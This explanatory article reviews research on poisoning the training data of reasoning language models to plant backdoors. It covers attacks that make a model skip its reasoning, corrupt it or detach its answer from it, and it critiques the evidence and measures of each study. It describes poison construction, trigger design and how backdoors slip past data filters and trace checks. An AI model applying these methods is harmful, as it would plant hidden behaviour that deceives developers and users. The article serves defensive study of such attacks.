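# Can poisoned training data plant backdoors that bypass a model's reasoning?

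## Backdoors, poisoned data and models that reason

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is behaviour learned in training that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. For example, a chatbot might answer English questions in English, but switch to German whenever a question mentions a particular person's name. The name is the trigger, and users who never type it see an ordinary chatbot. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a backdoor of this kind, which switched it from English to German, partly because they could measure the effect without further training. More harmful backdoors make a model comply with requests that it would otherwise refuse.

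One way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns. The attacker changes only the data, and the developer still trains the model. The idea dates to *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), which made face-recognition systems mistake anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses for a chosen person. About 50 poisoned photographs among some 600,000 gave a success rate above 90%, even though the attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the data. A few months earlier, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) had studied a much stronger attacker, who carries out the whole training and hands the customer a finished model. The two papers therefore have different threat models, which are descriptions of what an attacker can change, knows and wants. Results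 under one threat model are often weak evidence about another.

Language models that reason step by step write out a reasoning trace, which can run to thousands of words, before they answer. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* that this trace both helps and hinders an attacker. Traces are full of false starts and detours, so a bad step is hard to notice. But a model that keeps working on the problem often corrects the bad step before it answers.

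### The attacker's two aims, and how to measure them

Write f for the poisoned model and f₀ for the model that the same training would have produced without the poison. Let x be an ordinary prompt, x + t the same prompt with the trigger in it, and B the set of responses that show the attacker's behaviour (in the example, responses in German). The attacker wants two things:

Pr[ f(x + t) ∈ B ] ≥ 1 − ε, for some small ε

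Pr[ f(x) = y ] ≈ Pr[ f₀(x) = y ], for every response y

The first line means that the trigger nearly always works. It adapts the definition that Chen and colleagues gave for classifiers, where B was a single label and a probability above 90% counted as high. The second line means that without the trigger, the model behaves as if nobody had poisoned it. A developer who trains a model once has no f₀ to compare it with and has to rely on ordinary tests instead.

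Researchers measure these aims with three percentages. Suppose a tester takes 100 English prompts and gives the German-switching chatbot three versions of each. All the counts in this example are invented.

| Version of the 100 prompts | Replies in German | Replies in English | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the trigger name | 94 | 6 | Attack success rate: 94% |
| With no name | 1 | 99 | Clean accuracy: 99% |
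| With a similar but wrong name | 12 | 88 | Near-trigger accuracy: 88% |

An attacker wants all three measures to be high. A model that answered everything in German would have a perfect attack success rate but a clean accuracy of zero, and its developer would find the fault within minutes. Near-trigger accuracy measures how precisely the backdoor responds to its trigger. At 88%, about one wrong name in eight sets off the backdoor, so users will eventually find it by accident. Chen and colleagues used an earlier version of this test, counting how often the wrong key opened the backdoor and aiming for 0%.

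An attack success rate is meaningful only when compared with how often the behaviour happens without the backdoor. Models almost never reply in German to an English prompt by chance, so a rate of 94 in 100 must come from the backdoor. But if the attacker wants wrong answers to hard maths problems, and the clean model already fails 30 in 100, then 40 failures in 100 with the trigger prove very little.

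Clean accuracy measures only how often the backdoor stays inactive, so a model could score 99% on it while getting worse at everything else. Foerster and colleagues therefore also ran their poisoned models on standard benchmarks. Their clean model scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and the poisoned versions scored between 23.3% and 36.6%. Two larger benchmarks showed no comparable drop. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so ten percentage points is three problems, and it is hard to tell from these scores whether poisoning harmed the models' general abilities.

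### How developers train a reasoning model

Training has two broad phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes the model with selected examples, preferences and rewards. Most companies describe these phases only in outline, but the Allen Institute for AI has published the data for every stage of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is therefore the best source on what goes into each phase.

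Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, including crawled web text and a large collection of academic PDFs. A shorter stage followed with 100 billion tokens, chosen more carefully and including some reasoning traces. Anyone who publishes a web page could contribute to such a corpus.

Next came supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) represents each example as a triple (x, z, y) of question, reasoning trace and answer. Training raises log Pr(z, y | x), the log-probability that the model, given x, writes exactly z and then y. The model is trained to imitate every word of the trace, whether or not that word helped produce the answer. At this stage, an outsider's text can teach a model how to reason as well as what to conclude. Olmo 3's smaller reasoning model learned from about 2.27 million such examples. Many of the questions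 came from public datasets, including some 83,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot. Other developers' models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote the traces, so a fault in those models could pass into the new one even if no human wrote a bad example.

Preference training shows the model two responses to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. The Olmo team used 200,000 prompts. A strong model supplied the preferred responses, and a much weaker one supplied the rejected responses. The team filtered only the preferred responses because it believed that even a wrong rejected response gives a useful contrast.

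The last stage was reinforcement learning on roughly 105,000 prompts. The model writes its own traces, and a reward determines which attempts are reinforced. For mathematics, a program compares the final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs tests. For general chat, another language model gives a score. A rule that checks only the final answer will reinforce any trace that happens to end in a correct one. An attacker has fewer targets at this stage because there are no example traces to corrupt. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) points out that an attacker can reach it only through the prompts or the rewards.

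The order of training stages varies. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes DeepSeek-R1's recipe as fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, then both again, with each round supplying material for the next. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained five specialist models by reinforcement learning, merged them, and did supervised fine-tuning last. The order matters for poisoning because the effect of a bad example has to survive any later stages. Olmo 3 went through two more stages after fine-tuning, and K2-Horizon's largest model went through none.

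Commercial developers draw on similar sources. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists public web crawls, data from the code-sharing site GitHub and the model-sharing site HuggingFace, private datasets from third parties, synthetic text, and chats and coding sessions from users who allow it. The text alone comes to more than 10 trillion tokens. Anthropic adds in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that workers on outside platforms help with preference selection. Outside data therefore enters training at several stages, though this does not show that an attacker could insert a chosen example at any of them.

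### The trace and the answer

The finished model divides its output in two. One special marker opens the reasoning trace and another opens the answer. Because the model writes from left to right, the probability of the whole output splits into two factors:

Pr(z, y | x) = Pr(z | x) × Pr(y | x, z)

The first factor is the probability of a reasoning trace z, and the second is the probability of an answer y given that trace. A backdoor can change the first factor by corrupting z, so that the bad reasoning changes the answer, or it can change the second by leaving z looking normal and altering y.

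The formula leaves open how strongly y depends on z. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, call a visible trace "suggestive evidence, not proof of mechanism", because it can omit whatever drove the answer or be a rationalisation written afterwards. Foerster and colleagues added 280 examples with poisoned traces and correct answers to a fine-tuning set. On 400 test prompts, the backdoor appeared in about 64% of the traces but only 14% of the answers. Either figure alone would be misleading, so attack success rates for reasoning models should be reported separately for traces and answers.

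Developers often check only the trace or only the answer. The Olmo team, for example, removes the trace before scoring a response on its benchmarks, so a response with a strange trace but the right answer gets a full score.

### Five conditions for a working attack

Poisoned data can give an attacker a usable backdoor in a reasoning model only if five conditions all hold.

1. Access. The attacker has to get examples into data that the developer actually trains on. In its own account of the study by Souly and colleagues, Anthropic takes this to be the main limit on attackers, more than the number of examples they can insert. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reasoning*, a survey of backdoors in reasoning models, make a related complaint about one large family of attacks: most of them presuppose access to fine-tuning data that developers typically restrict.

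2. Enough examples. The number of poisoned examples is the poison count, and their share of all the training data is the poison rate. The 50 photographs of Chen and colleagues were a rate of less than 0.01%. If success depends on the rate, larger training sets protect a model by dilution. If it depends on the count, they do not.

3. Survival. What the model learns from the poison has to last through all the training that follows. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly wore down their language-switching backdoor. Later training does not always help the defender, though. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) considers an attacker who poisons only the earlier data and has no access to the reinforcement learning, and its title gives the finding.

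4. Effect on the answer. The trigger has to change what the model finally says or does, despite the reasoning in between, whether the backdoor suppresses that reasoning, corrupts it or leaves it without influence.

5. Escape from detection. The examples have to get past checks on the data, and the backdoor has to get past tests of the finished model. The Olmo team removed fine-tuning examples with unfinished reasoning, heavy repetition or code that failed its tests. Those are rules for quality, and none of them looks for a trigger. Clean-label poisoning, which leaves each question and its correct answer unchanged, would also pass any check that compares answers alone.

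The conditions are not independent, but if they were, and each had a 50% chance of holding, an attack would succeed about 3% of the time. Some of them also conflict. Adding poisoned examples may make a backdoor more reliable, but it also gives a filter more chances to detect one of those examples. Hu and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between effectiveness and stealth in the choice of trigger. Experiments usually assume that several of the conditions hold in order to test one. For example, researchers may put poisoned examples directly into the fine-tuning set and train on it without filtering. A high attack success rate in such an experiment is evidence only about the condition being tested.

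## What bypassing a model's reasoning can mean

Researchers use "bypass" for three different things that a backdoor can do to a model's reasoning, and evidence that one of them works is weak evidence for the others. For example, a model might be asked how many pens a shop has left if it starts with 12 boxes of 8 pens and gives away 6 pens. A model that reasons properly works out that 12 × 8 = 96 and 96 − 6 = 90, and answers 90. If a trigger in the prompt makes it answer 80 instead, the backdoor could have caused this in any of these three ways.

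| Name | Reasoning trace | Answer | What an observer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping | None | 80 | A missing trace |
| Corruption | 12 × 8 = 86, and 86 − 6 = 80 | 80 | A faulty trace that leads to the answer |
| Detachment | 12 × 8 = 96, and 96 − 6 = 90 | 80 | A sound trace that does not match the answer |

We can define these with the two factors of the earlier formula, Pr(z | x) for the trace and Pr(y | x, z) for the answer given the trace. As before, x + t is the prompt with the trigger in it.

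- Skipping: Pr(z is empty | x + t) ≈ 1. The model goes straight to its answer.
- Corruption: the trigger makes faulty traces likely, but Pr(y | x + t, z) ≈ Pr(y | x, z). The model still draws its answer from the trace, and the trace is wrong.
- Detachment: Pr(z | x + t) ≈ Pr(z | x), but Pr(y | x + t, z) differs from Pr(y | x, z). The model reasons as usual and then gives an answer that the reasoning did not produce.

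### How to tell them apart

Skipping is easy to detect because a tester only has to measure the length of the trace. To tell corruption from detachment, the tester can run the model with and without the trigger, save both traces, and then make the model answer each version of the prompt with the other version's trace already in place. The backdoor works by corruption if the error now appears on the prompt without the trigger, and by detachment if it still appears on the prompt with the trigger.

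Here are invented results for 100 questions, in wrong answers:

| Prompt | Trace in place | Skipping | Corruption | Detachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With trigger | From the triggered run | 70 | 90 | 90 |
| With trigger | From the clean run | 8 | 10 | 88 |
| No trigger | From the triggered run | 70 | 87 | 8 |
| No trigger | From the clean run | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Skipping the reasoning and corrupting it give the same pattern, because an empty trace has the same effect as a very bad one. The tester should therefore check the trace's length first. Real backdoors may also combine these types, with high error counts in both middle rows.

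The tester has to know the trigger and be able to insert text into the model's trace, so the test suits researchers who planted the backdoor themselves better than developers looking for one. A model may also behave oddly when it has to continue from a trace it would not have written.

### Skipping: the BoT attack

*BoT* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor whose only effect is to stop the model from reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned each of five open reasoning models on 200 poisoned and 200 clean examples. The models were versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the 7-billion-parameter Marco-o1 and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ. The poisoned examples contained the trigger and went straight to the answer, while the clean ones kept their full reasoning. One version of the attack used supervised fine-tuning. Another used direct preference optimisation,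 a common form of preference training, to make the model favour the bare answer when the trigger was present and the reasoned one otherwise.

With an ordinary phrase as the trigger, the attack succeeded between 92.9% and 100% of the time. Without the trigger, the models still reasoned on at least 96.4% of prompts. The backdoor was more reliable than asking the models to answer without thinking, which had no effect on four of the five models and worked 56.2% of the time on Marco-o1.

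Accuracy fell sharply. These are the scores of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model after supervised fine-tuning, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Unpoisoned model | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (school word problems) | 92.4 | 94.0 | 15.2 |
| MATH-500 (competition-style maths) | 92.8 | 93.0 | 25.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 55.5 | 53.3 | 16.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 35.7 | 32.1 | 12.5 |

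Zhu and colleagues argue that the damage grows with difficulty. When they graded maths problems into four levels, the trigger made this model lose 3.2% of its accuracy on the easiest level and 82.7% on the hardest. That makes sense, since simple sums don't need a long derivation. But the benchmark results don't follow the same pattern, because the trigger did more damage on school word problems than on competition-style ones. A problem that is easy for a person can still require a model to write out several steps.

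Zhu and colleagues counted a success whenever the space reserved for the trace was empty, regardless of what came after it. After supervised fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 1,487 tokens without the trigger and only 18 with it, which leaves no room for reasoning. After preference training, however, the 14-billion-parameter version still averaged 641 tokens when triggered. That is long for a bare answer, and some of the text may be reasoning that has moved from the trace into the answer. A test of whether a model skips reasoning should therefore measure the whole output. The extra text does not always help. The preference-trained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 197 tokens and scored 25.2% on MATH-500, practically the same as the supervised fine-tuned version did with 18.

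With skipping, the trigger makes the model guess hastily and do worse on hard problems, but the attacker cannot choose which wrong answers it gives. Skipping may also be useful to an attacker in another way. Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Thought-Transfer* that it removes whatever safety benefit the extended reasoning provides.

BoT is suggestive but incomplete evidence about data poisoning. The poison consisted only of training examples, so the method doesn't require editing the weights directly. But the attacker chose the whole fine-tuning set, ran the training, and poisoned half of the examples. Someone who slips examples into another developer's dataset would be very unlikely to reach that rate, and on Marco-o1 the backdoor became much less reliable at low poison rates.

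### Corruption: the ShadowCoT attack

In *ShadowCoT*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) aimed to make a model reason fluently towards a wrong answer. They attacked LLaMA-2-7B, Falcon-7B, Mistral-7B and a DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Only the DeepSeek model is a reasoning model in the sense used here. The other three are older general models that write out steps when prompted to.

Supervised fine-tuning first trained the model on questions containing a trigger, each paired with a plausible but flawed chain of steps and the wrong answer they lead to. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for flawed reasoning that read well and was hard to spot. Finally, people picked the best of the resulting traces for a second round of supervised fine-tuning.

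Zhao and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a successful attack. The highest success rate was 94.4%, for Mistral-7B on a set of algebra questions, and in 89.7% of cases the reasoning steps were also wrong. The clean Mistral-7B missed only 11.3% of the algebra questions, so the trigger accounts for most of the 94.4%. Without the trigger, the attacked Mistral-7B's average accuracy over four benchmarks was 88.8%, compared with 89.1% before the attack.

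Their measure of corrupted reasoning is weaker. It counts a step as hijacked if it differs at all from the corresponding step of a reference solution. Taken literally, that would include steps in a correct solution that takes another route. For Mistral-7B, the hijack rate rose from 75.6% at the first step to 91.2% at the fifth. Some of this rise is expected, because a wrong number in one step carries into every later calculation that uses it.

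An attacker using poisoned data alone would probably fall well short of the headline figure. In ShadowCoT, a separate program compares every prompt with the trigger phrase. If they are similar enough, it swaps in altered weights for certain attention heads, the parts of the network that relate words to one another. More code then adjusts the model's internal states and its choice of words while it writes. The attacker therefore has to control the weights and the software that runs the model, as well as the training.

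A model trained on poisoned data has to learn to recognise the trigger, but in ShadowCoT ordinary software does this. When the software finds no trigger, the model keeps its original weights, so unsurprisingly clean accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. Poisoned examples that change one shared set of weights might reduce clean accuracy more.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the attack with parts removed. Without the code that adjusts internal states and word choice, the success rate on Mistral-7B fell from 91.3% to 78.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights did slightly better than the full attack, at 93.1%. This result is the paper's best evidence that training examples alone might be enough to corrupt reasoning, but it is weak evidence because the attacker still ran the training, and it is unclear whether this version kept any of the run-time code.

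Chaudhari and colleagues list ShadowCoT next to BoT as an attack that poisons training data. That fairly describes ShadowCoT's first stage, but not the complete system. A newer attack in the same family, *Unreal Thinking* (2026), changes both the trace and the final output through an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a finished model. It too depends on the victim running weights the attacker supplied.

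### Detachment: a sound trace and a wrong answer

None of these attacks was designed to produce detachment, but ShadowCoT sometimes produced something like it by accident. Zhao and colleagues found that the final answer was wrong more often than the reasoning was. They called this "shortcutting" and measured how often a triggered answer was wrong even though every step in the trace matched the reference. It was more common in LLaMA-2-7B and the DeepSeek model, especially on school arithmetic, than in Mistral-7B. The same attack can therefore work by corruption on some questions and by detachment on others.

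This is a useful published test for detachment, but it has two gaps. An empty trace contains no wrong steps, so the formula would also count a skipped trace as detachment. Checking the trace's length first would fix that. The measure also cannot detect the reverse problem, in which the trace and answer are both wrong but the trigger caused each separately. Only swapping the traces would reveal this.

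Other evidence suggests that a model's reasoning trace and its answer can diverge. In the experiment by Foerster and colleagues, the backdoor affected far fewer answers than traces. Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) found in *Process or Result?* that, even without a backdoor, altering a few tokens at the end of a chain of reasoning in a model's input can make the model ignore the correct steps before them. This makes it plausible that training could teach a model to ignore good reasoning in response to a trigger, but it doesn't show that training can do so.

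Hu and colleagues instead classify reasoning backdoors by how the attacker instils the behaviour. "Associative" backdoors link a trigger directly to an output, "passive" ones make the model follow a planted rule, and "active" ones make it generalise from bad examples. The scheme is useful for sorting papers but less useful for deciding what to look for, because the associative group includes both BoT, which leaves no reasoning trace, and attacks that force a particular answer and could leave a normal trace.

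### Longer reasoning with the same conclusion

Some attacks on reasoning do not bypass it. In *BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the trigger makes the model reason at enormous length, ideally without changing its answer. The attacker aims to waste the victim's time and money.

Liu and colleagues' threat model is closer to real data poisoning than those of BoT and ShadowCoT. The attacker can change only a fraction of the fine-tuning data and has no control over the training procedure or the software that runs the model. They fine-tuned six open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 500 examples, 30% of them poisoned. The poisoned examples had padded reasoning traces but kept their correct answers. This was still not clean-label poisoning, because the questions contained the trigger.

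An attack counted as successful if the trace became more than twice as long. Attacks succeeded every time in 23 of the 24 combinations of model, benchmark and amount of padding, and 94.87% of the time in the other. On average, traces grew 7 to 18 times longer on MATH-500 and 30 to 64 times longer on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. For a 32-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues estimate that a reply that normally takes 5 to 10 seconds would take 3 to 5 minutes.

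Whether the answers stayed the same depends on the model. For the two largest, the reported change in accuracy was usually zero and never more than 8% in the main experiments. For two of the smaller ones, it reached 82% and 86% on GSM8K. These two changes are probably losses. The paper reports them with minus signs, which by its formula would mean gains, but gains that large are hard to believe for models that can already do school arithmetic. None of these percentages is precise, because each setting had only 15 test questions.

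On a large model, BadThink produces a long but sound trace, and the answer agrees with it, so the attack is not skipping, corruption or detachment as defined above. On a small model, the padding may confuse the reasoning that follows, which would make the attack corruption. The same poisoned data can therefore have different effects on different models, and the attacker's intention is not enough to tell which kind of backdoor has resulted.

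### Attacks through the prompt

Two well-known attacks are often listed as reasoning backdoors although they involve no training. One is *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which assumes an attacker who can edit the prompt but not the training data or the weights. Many prompts include a few worked examples to show the model how to reason. The attacker adds a trigger and one extra step, such as multiplying the result by a fixed number, to some of these examples, and also puts the trigger in the user's question. The model then copies the extra step.

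This worked 97.0% of the time on GPT-4, averaged over six benchmarks, and 76.6% of the time on Llama 2, the least affected of the four models. Two simpler attacks without the extra reasoning step never exceeded 18.3%. The difference is good evidence of corruption, because the wrong answer usually did not appear without a bad step leading to it.

*DarkMind* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) hid its instructions in a customised chatbot of the kind that anyone can publish in OpenAI's GPT Store. The trigger is something that appears in the model's own reasoning, such as an addition sign, and the user's question need not contain it. Some versions alter the calculation immediately, so the error carries through all the later steps. Others let the model finish a correct solution and then add steps that change the result. This second pattern is still corruption rather than detachment, even though most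 of the trace is right, because the answer follows from the last steps. On OpenAI's o1 model, DarkMind succeeded in 69.4% to 100% of the arithmetic cases in which the trigger came up, depending on the dataset and trigger type.

Neither attack poisons training data or changes the weights, so the poisoned model f and the clean model f₀ are the same, and deleting the prompt removes the backdoor. Guo and colleagues stress that their attacker never has to intercept a user's messages. Chaudhari and colleagues reply, in effect, that someone still has to control the instructions whenever the model runs. Both are right, but the second point matters more here. BadChain and DarkMind show that models will follow a bad step to a bad answer when a prompt contains the pattern, but not that an attacker could teach the same behavior through a small share of the training data.

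### What an observer could notice

A missing trace is the easiest sign to check for, since a program can count tokens. But users may not be able to notice it. Zhu and colleagues point out that o1 typically hid its reasoning from them. A defence that reads traces also fails when the trace is empty, as Hu and colleagues note, unless it treats the absence as suspicious. A missing trace does not prove that anyone poisoned the model, either. The same survey describes a version of BoT in which text added to the prompt makes an unmodified model skip its reasoning.

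Anyone who checks the steps can see that a trace is faulty, but checking thousands of words can be slow. Three automatic checks caught an average of only 11.7% of ShadowCoT's triggered outputs. One asked the model to re-examine its own reasoning and flagged cases where the steps contradicted the answer, which is a test for detachment. It caught only 11.3%, because the steps and the answer agree in a corrupted trace. Recomputing each step independently would be a fairer test, at least in mathematics.

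Detachment should be easiest to catch in mathematics, where a program can compare the last result in the trace with the answer. It is harder to catch in advice or an essay, because the trace may weigh several options without settling on one. None of these checks depends on whether the trace mentions the trigger.

All of them depend on having a trace to read. Parekh (2026), in *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, attacked small experimental models that reason in hidden numerical states and write out only the answer. With control of the whole training process, Parekh switched at least 99% of previously correct answers to the attacker's choice on the benchmarks used for training. Individual hidden states still pointed to the correct answer, which looks like detachment, but Parekh traces the error to the sequence of states as a whole, which would make it corruption. An observer would have to analyse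 such a model's internal states to tell the two apart.

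## When only the reasoning in the training data is poisoned

Because bad steps are hard to notice in a long reasoning trace, Foerster and colleagues poisoned only the traces and left every question and answer unchanged. The backdoor then appeared in far more traces than answers, and the researchers conclude that reasoning gives a model some protection against poisoning. The measurements are fairly solid, but the conclusion is less secure, because the poisoned examples paired bad reasoning with unchanged answers, which may have taught the model to ignore that reasoning.

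### How the poison linked one problem to another

The clean training data came from *s1*, in which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general model with 32 billion parameters, on only 1,000 hard questions with reasoning traces and got a strong reasoning model. One of Google's Gemini models had written the traces and answers. Foerster and colleagues used the same method, but trained an adapter instead of all the weights, which takes less computing power. They mixed poisoned examples into the 1,000 clean ones and trained on the whole set ten times.

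Each poisoned trace starts on the problem in the question but soon switches to a different one, presented as equivalent, and solves that instead. The example then ends with the correct answer to the original question. The trigger is the problem itself, however the user phrases it, rather than a special word. The attacker hopes that the model will make the same switch and answer the wrong problem.

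The problems formed chains of four. Some examples linked the first problem to the second, others the second to the third, and others the third to the fourth. No example linked the first directly to the fourth, so someone who found a bad trace would see only part of the plan. In the mathematical chain, each problem asked for the remainder after dividing a large product by 1,000. The first problem used a factorial (8! is 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1), and the others used the product of the first x numbers in the Fibonacci, Lucas or Mersenne sequence. The other two chains were programming problems, one about overlapping intervals and one about subsequences of a list of numbers.

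The paper's main results table lists the highest dose as 280 poisoned examples, but 210 is more likely to be right. A chain of four problems has three links, and 70 examples for each link makes 210. That also matches the paper's stated poison rate, since 210 is 17.4% of 1,210. 280 is the number of test prompts that reused numbers from the training data, 70 for each of the four problems.

### The gap between traces and answers

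Foerster and colleagues tested each model on 400 prompts with numbers that the poisoned examples had not used, 100 for each problem in the chain. They counted a trace as diverted only if it ended on the wrong problem, and an answer as diverted only if it addressed a different problem from the one in the question. A language model did most of the sorting, and the researchers rechecked the unclear cases by hand. These are the results for the mathematical chain, with the number of poisoned examples corrected as above:

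| Poisoned examples | Poison rate | Diverted traces | Diverted answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.9% | 0% | 0% | 73% |
| 60 | 5.7% | 10.25% | 3.25% | 67% |
| 90 | 8.3% | 23.75% | 5.5% | 67.25% |
| 120 | 10.7% | 30.75% | 4.5% | 66% |
| 150 | 13.0% | 58% | 11.75% | 67.5% |
| 180 | 15.3% | 57.5% | 13% | 66.75% |
| 210 | 17.4% | 63.75% | 14% | 68% |

Thirty poisoned examples had no effect. With more, diverted traces became much more common. Diverted answers rose too, but were only a seventh to a third as common as diverted traces. The most surprising result is how little accuracy changed (last column). The model that was never diverted got 73% of its answers right, and the model that ended on the wrong problem in 255 of 400 traces got 68% right. The difference is only 20 answers and could be chance.

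The poison worked better on the traces than the 63.75% suggests, because a quarter of the prompts concerned the last problem in the chain, and no poisoned example led from that problem to another. On the other three problems, the model followed the planted links in 83, 79 and 70 traces out of 100. But it rarely followed more than one link, so the most original part of the attack, spreading the poison over several examples, hardly worked. At the highest dose, only 3 of the 100 traces on the first problem continued to the third, and none reached the fourth.

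At the highest dose, the poison also diverted far more traces than answers in the two programming chains. For intervals, it diverted 41.25% of traces and 9.25% of answers, and 47% of answers were correct. For subsequences, the figures were 35.75%, 8.25% and 49.5%. Foerster and colleagues suspect that the links worked less well here because the linking sentences were longer and clumsier. The lower accuracy is hard to interpret because the paper gives no score for a clean model on the same prompts.

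The share of correct answers is also a weaker measure than it looks. Every factorial from 15! upwards ends in at least three zeros, so its remainder is 0. The same is true of the product of the first 15 or more Fibonacci numbers. If a trace switched from the factorial to the Fibonacci problem, the model could copy the trace's result into its answer and still be right. With 100 different test numbers, this would be true of at least 86. The programming chains have a similar flaw. The largest number of intervals that don't overlap one another, plus the fewest you must remove to stop any overlapping, always equals the total, so if the trace contains the answer to one problem, the model can subtract it from the total to get the other.

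The count of diverted answers can also miss cases. Foerster and colleagues describe outputs in which the answer returned to the original problem but gave the diverted trace's result without explanation. Their rule doesn't count such answers as diverted, because they are still about the right problem. The poison therefore probably influenced more than 14% of answers, but it is unlikely to have influenced many more, since the overall rate of wrong answers rose only from 27% to 32% between the lowest dose and the highest.

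### Performance on ordinary problems

The poison did little measurable harm elsewhere. These are the benchmark scores, in per cent, with the poisoned models at the highest dose:

| Model | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | GPQA Diamond (198 science questions) | MATH-500 (500 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 26.7 | 49.0 | 84.0 |
| Clean reasoning model | 43.3 | 54.0 | 89.0 |
| Poisoned, mathematical chain | 33.3 | 57.6 | 89.8 |
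| Poisoned, interval chain | 33.3 | 56.6 | 88.2 |
| Poisoned, subsequence chain | 33.3 | 56.1 | 88.2 |

The drop on the AIME, from 13 problems solved to 10, has little to do with the backdoor. The model trained on 30 poisoned examples never showed the backdoor, yet it solved only 9. All nine poisoned models in the paper scored below the clean model on the AIME, but they were all compared with the same single clean run, which may have scored high by chance. On GPQA Diamond, all nine scored slightly above the clean model.

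These scores also suggest that the poisoned models still made some use of their traces, because they kept most of what the clean model had gained from learning to reason. If the poisoned models had learned to ignore bad reasoning, they did so mainly on the problems in the chain.

### Did the model correct itself?

Foerster and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between traces and answers. One is self-correction, in which the model detects that something is wrong and returns to the original problem. The other is disconnection, in which the answer doesn't depend much on the trace, so a bad trace has little effect on it.

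Open self-correction was rare, which matters to defenders because self-correction would suggest that a model that reasons more will be harder to poison. At the highest dose, Foerster and colleagues found only 17 outputs among 680 (400 from new prompts and 280 from prompts with numbers from training) in which the trace debated whether the two problems were really equivalent. Those 17 can't account for the gap on the 400 new prompts alone, where there were 199 more diverted traces than diverted answers.

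Self-correction inside the trace does not explain the gap either, because a trace that switches to another problem and then returns to the original does not count as diverted and is already excluded from the 63.75%. Such self-correction may well explain why the poison did not divert more traces. But when a diverted trace was still followed by a right answer, whatever kept the answer right mostly acted after the trace had ended on the wrong problem.

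Noticing the problem doesn't always lead to the right answer either. Foerster and colleagues print a trace in which the model has to find the remainder when 8! is divided by 1,000. Since 8! is 40,320, the answer is 320. The model switches to the Fibonacci product and gets 520. It then works out that the two problems are not equivalent and computes 320. But it treats the planted claim as something the user wrote, speculates about a mistranslation from Chinese, and settles on 520 because it decides the user probably wanted the Fibonacci answer.

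There could be more self-correction than the count shows. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes "silent error correction", in which a model makes a mistake in its trace and fixes it internally without writing the correction down. A count of explicit debates would miss these corrections, so 17 is a minimum. However, a model can also register an error internally without being able to fix it. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared detecting reasoning errors from the model's internal states with detecting them from the text. Using the internal states worked considerably better, but the researchers could not use that signal to improve the reasoning.

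If self-correction were the main protection, longer reasoning should also make poisoned answers less common. One attack by Chaudhari and colleagues weakened as they gave the model more time to reason, but strengthened again when they gave it even more.

### Or did the answer not depend on the trace?

A disconnect between the trace and the answer fits the counts better. In one of the printed examples, the trace starts on a factorial and follows all three links. The model then ignores that detour in its answer and solves the factorial problem by counting trailing zeros. It can do this because its answers include a short derivation, which gives it a second attempt at the problem.

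Foerster and colleagues hypothesize that the model learned to associate the marker that opens the trace with poisoned reasoning, and the marker that opens the answer with normal reasoning. Some outputs contained several of these markers by mistake, and the model could switch to a different problem at each one. The hypothesis is plausible, but it rests on a few unusual outputs rather than a controlled test. The researchers also found the opposite failure, where the trace solved the right problem correctly but the answer was still wrong.

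This is the mirror image of detachment, since the trace was wrong and the answer was usually right.

### Did reasoning protect the model, or did the training?

Foerster and colleagues describe their result as "an emergent form of backdoor robustness" and attribute it partly to the model's reasoning capabilities. A simpler possible explanation is that the model learned to give correct answers after bad traces, because every poisoned example followed that pattern.

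Supervised fine-tuning raises log Pr(z, y | x), which is the sum of log Pr(z | x) and log Pr(y | x, z), where x is the prompt, z is the reasoning trace and y is the answer. In a poisoned example, the trace is bad but the answer is correct, so training teaches the model both to write the bad trace and to give the correct answer after it. The second behaviour looks like robustness. The model made ten passes through 210 poisoned examples, so it was trained this way 2,100 times. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that the training "should in principle teach the model to ignore the poisoned parts" of a trace, but they do not test this explanation against the idea that reasoning itself protects the model.

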